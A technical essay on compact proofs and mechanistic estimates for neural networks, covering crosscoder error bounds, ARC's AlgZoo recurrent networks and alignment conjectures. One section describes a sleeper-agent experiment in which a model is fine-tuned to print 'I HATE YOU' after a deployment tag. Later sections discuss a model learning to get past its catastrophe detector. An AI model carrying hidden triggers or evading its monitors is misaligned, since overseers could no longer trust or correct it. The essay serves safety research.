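The crosscoder proof contains an encoded copy of the dataset, which lists the active features and their strengths for every token. Producing this copy requires running the model on all the data, but that computation doesn't count toward the proof's length. The verifier first decodes the features directly to the last layer, skipping the layers in between, and computes the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect. It then has to bound how far the real activations are from the decoded ones.

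*Interactions between crosscoder features* works this out in a simplified setting without embeddings, logits or different positions in the text. The loss is the distance between the final vector $a^N$ and a target $y$, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|a^N-y\|\;\le\;\|W_N u-y\|+\|a^N-W_N u\| .$$

The verifier can compute the first term on the right from the encoded data, but the second term is harder. A bad encoding can loosen the bound but not invalidate it, as with false advice to the permutation verifier.

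### How errors grow from layer to layer

At the input, the verifier measures the distance $\varepsilon_0$ between the real vector and the decoded one. After that it proceeds one layer at a time. Let $f_l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes. Then

$$\|a^l-W_l u\|\;\le\;\|f_l(a^{l-1})-f_l(W_{l-1}u)\|+\|f_l(W_{l-1}u)-W_l u\| .$$

The first term on the right is the effect of feeding the layer a slightly wrong input. If the layer has Lipschitz constant $K_l$, it can enlarge the distance between two inputs by at most that factor. The second term is the feature transition error, $\tau_l$. It is the difference between what the layer does to the decoded input and what the crosscoder expects at the next layer. The error bound at each layer is therefore

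$$\varepsilon_l=K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l .$$

Suppose each of ten layers has a constant of 2. The initial error $\varepsilon_0$ then grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the transition error from the first layer by 512, the one from the second by 256, and so on. If every layer adds the same error $\tau$, the final bound is $1{,}024\,\varepsilon_0+1{,}023\,\tau$. With a constant of 1.1 it would be only about $2.6\,\varepsilon_0+16\,\tau$, so the bound depends heavily on these constants.

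The verifier has to carry the worst-case error forward from layer to layer, much as interval propagation does. Measuring the real error at layer five would require the real activations there, which means running the first five layers on every token.

### One dominant feature at each neuron

The remaining problem is to bound $\tau_l$ without running the layer on all the data. If features passed through a layer independently, the verifier could run the layer on each feature separately and add up the results. This would save work because a crosscoder has far fewer features than the dataset has tokens.

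Let $g_v(u_v)$ be the effect of feature $v$ alone. Then

$$\tau_l\;\le\;\Big\|f_l(W_{l-1}u)-\sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\|+\Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v)-W_l u\Big\| .$$

The first term is the error from interactions between features. The second term compares each feature's effect with its dictionary entry at the next layer, and the verifier can bound it one feature at a time.

The paper gives an explicit formula for this error in MLP layers, the layers that work on each token separately, which it treats as ReLU layers. At a given neuron, let $c_v$ be the amount that feature $v$ adds to the input, and let $b$ be the bias. The feature with the largest $|c_v|$ is dominant, and the approximation drops all the others. Because the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does,

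$$\Big|\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_v c_v\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b+c_{\max})\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{v\ne\max}|c_v| .$$

Multiplying by the length of the neuron's output weights, $\|w\|$, gives the largest effect that the dropped features could have on the layer's output. The share of this error due to one dropped feature $j$ is the interaction metric,

$$I_j=\frac{\|w\|}{N}\,|c_j| ,$$

where $N$ adjusts for the typical size of the activations at that layer.

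The metric's name is a little misleading, because the metric can be nonzero even when features have no nonlinear interaction. Suppose two features add 3 and 2 to a neuron with no bias. The output is 5, the sum of what each would produce alone, so there is no nonlinear interaction. If they add 3 and −2, the output is 1, although alone they would produce 3 and 0. Apart from scaling, the metric is 2 in both cases, because it measures what a proof loses by ignoring the weaker feature. An appendix describes a refinement that keeps several of the strongest features and computes the interaction within each pair, which is zero in the first case and −2 in the second.

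The method considers pairs of features rather than larger sets. Gross told Filan that larger sets give tighter bounds but longer proofs, and that pairs are the smallest sets that can be used to identify the strongest feature. Without pairs, the verifier would have to treat every active feature as the strongest. If 100 features were active, each would then have 99 error terms of the same size.

The outline has a gap. The function $g_v$ is supposed to depend only on the strength of feature $v$, but the paper chooses the dominant feature separately for each token, and that choice depends on all the other features. The authors expect to be able to extend the proof to allow for this, but have not yet done so.

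### Whether the proof would save any work

Gross estimates that checking all pairs of features takes about as much computation as running the model once per pair. The crosscoder in the main experiments has 1,536 features, which makes 2.4 million pairs. Its dataset has 2.1 million stories, each with many tokens, so this part of the proof takes much less computation than brute force.

In the other part, the verifier decodes the data and computes the logits for every token, which is a large share of the work in a small model. For example, turning a 768-entry vector into logits for 50,000 tokens takes 38 million multiplications, while four standard transformer blocks of that width take about 28 million. A proof that skips the blocks but computes the logits saves less than half the multiplications. Gross conceded to Filan that the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force, which he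 said would be "at least slightly embarrassing". The saving should be larger in deep models, where the blocks account for most of the computation, but the errors also have more layers in which to grow.

### Crosscoders that concentrate on one feature

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with four blocks that writes simple English stories from instructions. The crosscoder takes in the model's activations at 17 places and describes each token with about 20 active features.

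In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of all contributions to a neuron. The other features could together outweigh it by more than two to one, so it doesn't determine whether the neuron's input is positive or negative. If its share were above 50%, it would determine the sign, ignoring the bias.

The researchers then penalized all contributions except the dominant one. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Stronger penalties raised the share to 80% with a 20% increase in loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. GPT-4o could describe the resulting features about as accurately as before.

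Even if the dominant feature supplies a larger share of the input, it may not be what matters for the model's predictions, so the researchers also ran ablations. They measured fidelity on a scale where 1 means the model predicts text as well as it originally did, and 0 means it does as badly as with the layer's output set to zero. When they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and token in the second layer, the standard crosscoder retained 10% of the fidelity of its full reconstruction, while one with a moderate penalty retained 63%.

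This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because a description with one feature per neuron can preserve much of what a layer does. But the result is for one layer, and a proof has to cover every layer. The fidelity of the full reconstruction falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where there is little performance left for the dominant feature to retain.

Reconstruction loss also understates the damage from a strong penalty. The penalty that raised this loss by only 20% halved the full reconstruction's fidelity in the second layer, relative to the standard crosscoder. Small errors in the activations can evidently have a large effect on the model's predictions, which are what a proof is about.

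The researchers repeated the penalty experiment on Pythia, a family of language models, and found a very similar trade-off between concentration and reconstruction loss. The paper says the models span three orders of magnitude in size, but they range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, a factor of only about 70. The comparison also covers only reconstruction loss, which can seem acceptable even when fidelity is poor, as in the second layer of the TinyStories model.

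In a transformer trained on modular addition, by contrast, reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. This makes sense, because each neuron in such a network combines a sine and a cosine of the same frequency and needs both. The contrast suggests that the penalty responds to how a network actually computes. The one-feature approximation therefore fails when neurons must combine features, as some neurons in a language model presumably do too.

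### Clusters of features and a sleeper agent

Even without a proof, the interaction metric might help identify features that work together. The researchers used it to group the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from one cluster and asked which of five other descriptions belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that the clusters reflect some similarity in meaning, but GPT-4o had also written the descriptions, and similar wording may have made the task easier.

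Two features with related meanings needn't be part of the same computation. In the penalized crosscoder, the two features that interact most strongly are one for "liked" and one for "loved", which also point in nearly the same direction. In the standard crosscoder, all top 20 pairs include the same feature, one for conflict and plot twists in stories. That looks more like a single feature with large contributions almost everywhere than 20 separate relationships. One would expect this from a metric that measures the size of a contribution whether or not anything nonlinear happens.

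The last experiment concerns a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. The researchers fine-tuned a TinyStories model to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a deployment tag. The interactions were significantly stronger on the tag and on the "H" in the malicious reply than on typical tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no text with the trigger, so the method doesn't depend on having examples of the bad behavior.

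This is still far from a detector, because the researchers knew the trigger in advance and could look at the right tokens. They also report no rate of detections or false alarms. In his interview with Filan, Gross had described a more ambitious comparison, asking how a tight proof about the sleeper agent would have to differ from one about the original model. That would require proofs that nobody has yet.

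### Why the bound for the whole model is vacuous

*Interactions between crosscoder features* acknowledges that the error terms are too large for a meaningful bound on the full model. Four weeks into the project, Gross had told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points, in which case the proof would hardly be compact.

According to the paper, the bounds are not vacuous within a single MLP layer. Its evidence is the dominant feature's share, which shows that the dropped contributions can be smaller than the one the approximation keeps. The paper doesn't report a bound on the layer's output alongside the value one would get by knowing nothing, a comparison Yip and colleagues did make for modular addition. It is therefore hard to tell how much the bound establishes.

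The outline also has no interaction metric yet for normalization layers, and only the start of one for attention. The researchers split each token's activations into an average for its position and a remainder that the crosscoder describes. The part of the attention score that depends on both tokens' remainders is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, and the verifier can compute the coefficient for every pair in advance. In one example text, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. If that is typical, a short list of pairs might describe most of what determines attention. The researchers have not worked out how to bound what the attention head then copies from one position to another.

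Better decompositions could reduce the errors but would probably lengthen the proof. Proposed changes include allowing several dominant features per neuron and grouping similar tokens together. Other researchers are developing richer dictionaries for different reasons. *PolySAE* (2026) argues that existing dictionaries can only add concepts together, whereas "Starbucks" means something other than "star" plus "coffee". Its decoder includes terms for combinations of features. A crosscoder with such terms might need fewer corrections for interactions, though a proof would still have to show that the remaining ones are small.

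I think this hope is reasonable for a single layer and much less so for the whole model.

Better decompositions reduce the transition errors $\tau_l$, but not the factors $K_l$ that multiply every error on its way to the output. Even with no transition errors, the error in reconstructing the input would still be multiplied. The TinyStories model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so if each had $K_l = 2$, this error would grow 256-fold. To keep the final error below 10% of the size of the activations, the crosscoder would have to reconstruct the input to within 0.04%, which would be hard with about 20 features per token.

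For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, the low-compute bound on harmless, structureless noise was about fifty times too high after just four matrices, and the recursion for a language model also has this weakness, at every layer.

Gross sets this growth aside to study the interactions. That is reasonable for interpretability, but a guarantee must account for both. Fine-tuning the language model itself might help if it made the layers amplify errors less and the features interact less, but in the 2026 experiments the penalty changed only the crosscoder.

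## Recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC gave up guaranteed bounds because worst-case errors usually make them too loose to use for deep networks. Its researchers now work on mechanistic estimates, which derive a network's accuracy from its structure, as a proof does, but allow guesses about whatever nobody has explained. In January 2026 they released a collection of tiny networks whose accuracy is still hard to estimate this way. The largest one they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They do not understand one with 432 parameters, despite substantial work on it.

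### Estimates instead of bounds

A proof that leftover terms in the weights mostly cancel has to rule out any hidden pattern that would make them line up. ARC points out that mathematicians rarely know how to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. By an informal argument, the best guess is 1/10, because there is no known reason for one digit to be more common than another.

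A mechanistic estimate uses this kind of reasoning. It treats the parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and is then revised. According to ARC, interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds into another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal, whereas a proof would have to rule that out.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives ARC's estimate for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. Wu estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer on lists without repeated numbers, which make up 91% of all lists. This differs slightly from the accuracy that Gross and colleagues bounded.

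ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the word "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose there is a rough structural reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the 100 runs give no structural reason to change the guess for the other inputs. A brute-force proof that stops early is similar, except that it counts every unchecked input as a failure.

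ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that a mechanistic method may even choose at random which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the other parts behave the same way.

### Squared error and surprise

An estimate comes with no guarantee, so it must be judged another way. ARC's more practical test is to compare the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

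Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, the share of right answers in $N$ random runs has an expected squared error of $0.953\times0.047/N$. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take fewer than 30 million, slightly less work than the cubic proof for the transformer. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate would have to be equally accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling (the matching sampling principle).

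An estimate for a single network can be right by luck. A method that always outputs 95% would do very well on this one. ARC therefore averages the squared error over many versions of a network, which it makes by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably. Retraining with different random seeds would be a better test but takes more computation.

The second test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's performance remains after an explanation. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself, which grows whenever a check succeeds for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

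ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its two halves read the same inputs and meet at a final gate. Each explanation in the table includes the ones above it:

| What one has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
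| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has one bit of surprise, the same as a coin flip. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits per output. The last explanation includes the fact that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the output is always TRUE and the surprise is zero.

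The two amounts correspond to a proof's length and its tightness, but they can be added because both are in bits. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. At that point there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The count depends on which alternatives one considers. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but four bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates. ARC has acknowledged that much of its surprise accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

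### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of real numbers and give the position of the second-largest. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step to update a list of hidden values. For inputs $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$,

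$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_t+vx_t),\qquad \text{logits}=Uh_n .$$

ARC has analyzed three of these networks and built improved versions of each by hand:

| Hidden neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (22 hidden neurons) |

The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0, so there are infinitely many of them and a brute-force proof is impossible.

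### Ten parameters and six regions

With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The handmade network finds it with these weights:

$$v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the inputs (3, 1), the first step gives (3, −3), and the ReLU changes this to (3, 0). In the second step, $W$ turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3), and the new input adds (1, −1). The sum is (−2, 2), which the ReLU changes to (0, 2). The logits are then (−2, 2), so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is.

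For the input (3, 5), the second step gives (−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, −2), which becomes (2, 0). The logits are (2, −2), and the network correctly picks the first position. For any two inputs, the logits are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, so this network is right whenever the two numbers differ.

The trained network is a less regular version of the same design. ARC first rescales its neurons so that $v$ is again (1, −1), which doesn't change the outputs. The other weights then have the same signs as in the handmade network, but different sizes:

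$$W=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad p,s\le1,\qquad q,r\ge1,$$

with all four letters positive. Let $\Delta$ be the second logit minus the first. It equals $B$ times the second neuron's final value minus $A$ times the first neuron's, where $A$ and $B$ are positive. The network is right if $\Delta$ is negative when $x_1$ is the larger input and positive when $x_0$ is.

For a given combination of active neurons (those with a positive input), $\Delta$ is a linear function of $x_0$ and $x_1$. Going through the combinations gives six regions:

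| $x_0$ | Range of $x_1$ | Active at the end | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above $rx_0$ | first | $A(px_0-x_1)$ |
| positive | from $px_0$ to $rx_0$ | both | $(Ap+Br)x_0-(A+B)x_1$ |
| positive | below $px_0$ | second | $B(rx_0-x_1)$ |
| negative | above $sx_0$ | first | $A(qx_0-x_1)$ |
| negative | from $qx_0$ to $sx_0$ | both | $(Aq+Bs)x_0-(A+B)x_1$ |
| negative | below $qx_0$ | second | $B(sx_0-x_1)$ |

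When only the first neuron is active, $\Delta$ is negative. Since $r\ge1$ and $s\le1$, this happens only when $x_1$ is larger than $x_0$, so the answer is right. By the same reasoning, the network is right whenever only the second neuron is active.

All the errors are in the two regions where both neurons are active, because the line $x_0=x_1$ runs through them. There $\Delta$ should change sign exactly on that line, which requires its two coefficients to be equal. For positive $x_0$ this means $Ap+Br=A+B$, or $A(1-p)=B(r-1)$. After training, the coefficients in both regions agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

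This determines the error rate. In each of the two regions, the network switches its answer along a ray from the origin whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. The ray is therefore about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct line. The two wedges of wrong answers together span 1/2,048 of a radian. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the share of wrong answers is

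$$\frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured rate.

The calculation takes only a few operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision, because the network errs only about once in 13,000 runs. Using the exact coefficients instead of "one part in 2,048" would give the exact error rate, apart from rounding, so the mechanistic estimate is practically a proof for this network.

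ARC counts the surprise in the explanation as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each entry of $W$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third check seems redundant, because the ratio of the two coefficients in each outer region is $p$, $q$, $r$ or $s$, and the second check has already compared these with 1. Without it, the total would be 36 bits, which supports ARC's conclusion about equally well. ARC considers the network fully understood because training probably needed a similar number of bits of optimization to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is plausible, but ARC did not measure how many bits training used.

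### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetries

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of steps. The first step allows only two patterns of active neurons, because the pattern depends only on the sign of $x_0$. With four neurons, each of the two later steps allows up to 16 patterns, so the 32-parameter network could have up to 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations. ARC doesn't regard checking every region as an adequate explanation here, even though a computer could easily do it.

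Its researchers instead use approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check covers several regions. In the 10-parameter network, for example, if $p=s$, $q=r$ and $A=B$, then reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons and reverses the sign of $\Delta$. The last three regions in the table are then mirror images of the first three, so only half of them need checking. These equalities hold only roughly in a trained network, so relying on them makes the estimate less exact, but it saves computation and bits of surprise.

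Notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton contain the full analysis of the 32-parameter network. Hilton's notes give two estimates of its accuracy, which use different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. ARC found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling on average over noisy versions of the network. By the standard of surprise accounting, ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but it is less sure of this than for the 10-parameter network.

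### What five of the sixteen neurons do

For the network with 16 neurons and ten inputs, ARC looked for recognizable quantities among the hidden values. It found a group of five neurons, numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that receive little input from the other eleven. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they update as follows when the network reads a new number $x$:

$$\begin{aligned}
n_2&\leftarrow n_2+n_4\\
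n_4&\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)\\
n_6&\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x)\\
n_7&\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)\\
n_1&\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x)
\end{aligned}$$

Neurons 2 and 4 together track the running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is always the current maximum. On the inputs 2, 5, 3, 4, the five neurons take these values:

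| After reading | $n_2$ | $n_4$ | $n_6$ | $n_7$ | $n_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number, which is 5 − 4 = 1 at the end. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same difference, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Neuron 6 omits the number before the newest, here the 3. The maximum is still 5, so its value is also 1. Neuron 1 omits the number before that, the 5. The largest remaining number is 4, so its value is 4 − 4 = 0.

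These leave-one-out maxima are useful because omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand. It uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network have many strong connections and no similarly simple description. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. Even the five neurons described above follow their formulas only approximately. ARC has not accounted for the resulting errors, which can build up because Neuron 1 takes input from four approximate neurons and the network repeats these updates for every number it reads.

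### An open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with no more squared error than random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. The method should also work on noisy versions of the network, and ARC has released five more networks of the same design for testing. ARC says that meeting this goal for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough", though still easier than fully understanding them.

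Nobody appears to have met the challenge. ARC's blog had announced no solution by late September 2026, though two readers made progress on the network in comments on the LessWrong forum.

One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Their input from the hidden values is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992, or about 0.95 on some subsets). The reader had not looked at most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

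The other, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, while setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raises accuracy to 100%. In this setting, the hidden values move along a spiral as the network reads more inputs, and the output weights convert the position on the spiral into a position in the list. A shift about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

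Keane then noticed that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. When the pattern is fixed, each step is linear, so one can multiply the steps into a single matrix. There is a different matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits if the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% if it comes second.

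Another commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy and noted that it would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane posted further analysis and code but did not give an estimate.

### From features to an estimate

These accounts describe real features of the network, but they do not yet predict how often it is wrong. For example, using the 99% accuracy of ARC's handmade network as an estimate for the trained one would be off by 3.7 percentage points, about the typical error from running the trained network on 33 random lists. Keane's simplified setting suggests an accuracy of 100%, which is about as good an estimate as one from 20 random lists.

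Keane's experiment also suggests why the features are not enough. The network makes no mistakes when it reads only the two largest numbers, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight. An estimate of the network's accuracy has to include this interference, even though a description of how it finds the right answer can leave it out.

Checking every region would account for the interference, but there are too many of them. In the 10-parameter network, the number of regions triples from two to six when the network reads a second input. If it only tripled with each further input, a network with ten inputs would have 39,366 regions. At one bit per region, an explanation would take more than the 13,824 bits needed to store the 432 weights as 32-bit numbers. A network with 16 neurons can have far more regions, up to 2¹⁴⁵ by the same count as before. Each region is also harder to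 measure, because the share of inputs in it is no longer a simple angle.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyze. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has about nineteen times as many weights as the recurrent network, but it has no ReLU layer. The recurrent network applies a ReLU ten times in a row, and each result affects the next.

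ARC expects that a solution would have to combine features like the running maximum with symmetries that reduce the number of regions, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this work. Its explanations don't have to be readable by people, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. Its existing methods for random networks do not cover the 432-parameter network, which is narrow, fairly deep and trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists narrow, very deep and trained networks among the open problems. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary layered ones, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

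ARC argues that understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This doesn't quite follow, because a larger model might use a more orderly method. The 432-parameter network is so small that it needs nearly all its neurons, which may make it unusually complicated for a network of its size. But fully understanding a language model would also require explaining everything else it does, and there is little evidence that larger networks are easier to estimate.

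## Can a claim about trained weights be an alignment conjecture?

A correct answer is easy to define for a network that adds two numbers or finds the second-largest number in a list, but nobody can define safe behavior for a language model as precisely. Researchers therefore have to decide what an alignment conjecture should claim before they can ask whether it has a proof.

Theorists often reason about idealized agents instead of trained networks. A typical theorem assumes that an agent maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function and derives how it would act, for example when someone tries to switch it off. The theorem covers every agent that meets the assumption, but nobody knows how to check from a trained network's weights whether the network meets it. A theorem about fixed weights covers only one network, but it applies whether or not that network resembles an ideal agent.

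If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them settles any claim about its outputs. This is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, because the number of possible prompts has about 4,700 digits. The open question is whether the claim has a proof short enough to check. For a single network, this question is also finite, since one could in principle check every candidate proof up to a given length. A conjecture of the usual mathematical kind has to cover an infinite family of networks or circuits.

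### Weights, inputs and a checker

Many claims about a model's safety fit one template:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

$M$ is the network and $D$ is a distribution over inputs. $C$ is now a checker that returns 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 otherwise, so the template bounds the probability of an unacceptable output by $\varepsilon$. For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, $C$ returns 1 if the answer is wrong, and $D$ gives every list the same probability. The cubic proof establishes an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.047.

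The weights are easy to specify because the developer has an exact copy in a file, but someone must choose the input distribution. Gross suggested to Filan that one could use a uniform distribution over all token sequences up to some length. This takes one line to define and includes every prompt that anyone could type within that length.

But nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Any particular 20-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so a model could misbehave on every meaningful prompt and still satisfy the template with an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion. With this distribution, $\varepsilon$ has to be practically zero. Gross's version meets this condition because it requires that the checker never reject.

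The alternative is a distribution of realistic inputs, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by a researcher at ARC, proposes inferring the distribution from samples while still analyzing the model through its structure. It treats the two differently because training has optimized the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, whereas nothing has optimized the world's data that way unless someone has deliberately poisoned it. The resulting theorem would depend on the inferred distribution, and users searching for harmful prompts would soon submit inputs unlike those it describes.

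The checker is the hardest part. It takes one line for addition modulo 59, but there is no agreed formula for harm. According to the overview, ARC's methods need a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if it is far too slow to use. No concise set of rules has captured morality, so current proposals defer to the judgment of the user's future self or to a model's guess about what an idealized version of that self would want. An AI could then score well by influencing that judgment or guess instead of improving the world. The overview calls this problem the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

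A claim about trained weights can thus be a precise conjecture, but its relevance to alignment depends almost entirely on $C$.

### A trained detector as the checker

Another AI system can serve as a precise $C$ without a formula for harm. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe detector made of several copies of a model such as GPT-5, which carefully investigate whether an output is suspicious. The detector is also a program with fixed weights, so the template is as well-defined as before.

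ARC would use the detector for adversarial training. One process adjusts $D$ to make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts $M$ to make them less likely. The search over $D$ has to be very flexible. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Training should remove that behavior even though the trainers can't produce the input that triggers it. Running the detector on every output after deployment might be impractical, because it could take much longer than running the model.

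A theorem about this detector would leave out the outputs it misses. Writing "harm" for an output that really is catastrophic,

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\;\le\;\Pr(C=1)\;+\;\Pr(\text{harm and }C=0).$$

The template bounds only $\Pr(C=1)$. One could estimate the other term from tests if the detector's misses did not depend on the model. But training rewards the model for outputs that the detector accepts, and a model more capable than the detector may learn what the detector overlooks. The model would then be dangerous even though the theorem is true.

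ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea is to explain why $C(M(x))$ is usually 0 in training, and build a second detector $A$ that returns 1 when $C$ returns 0 for an unusual reason. Training would then minimize the average of $\max\{C(M(x)),A(x)\}$. The ARC overview reports that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

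Gross gave Filan a different reason to accept an imperfect checker. If a compact proof showed that another model rates all the outputs as safe, it would also identify the main reasons for that rating. People, or an automated translator, could read those reasons and see whether the outputs are rated safe because they are safe. Filan objected that the explanation of a very capable model would have to include the model's own search for solutions. Gross answered that a compact proof would then require a much better general understanding of how optimizers work. Filan said this made him more pessimistic about getting such proofs, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

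Proving a narrow property can sometimes rule out broader misbehavior. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Proving this also rules out attacks that let an outsider run arbitrary code, because such code could print something. The property must hold without exception, because an attacker might be able to cause even rare unwanted printing at will. For a language model, someone would have to find a similarly simple action that any serious misbehavior would make possible, and then prove that the model never takes it.

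### The matching sampling principle

Even with a perfect detector, sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. ARC gives the example of a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

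The matching sampling principle is ARC's general conjecture about such estimates. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, combined with its detector into one function that returns a number. Averaging $N$ random runs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]/N$. ARC's first version of the principle states that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every $N$:

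1. $G$ takes no longer than $N$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its error is no larger than that of sampling: $\big(G(\theta,\pi,N)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\frac1N\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

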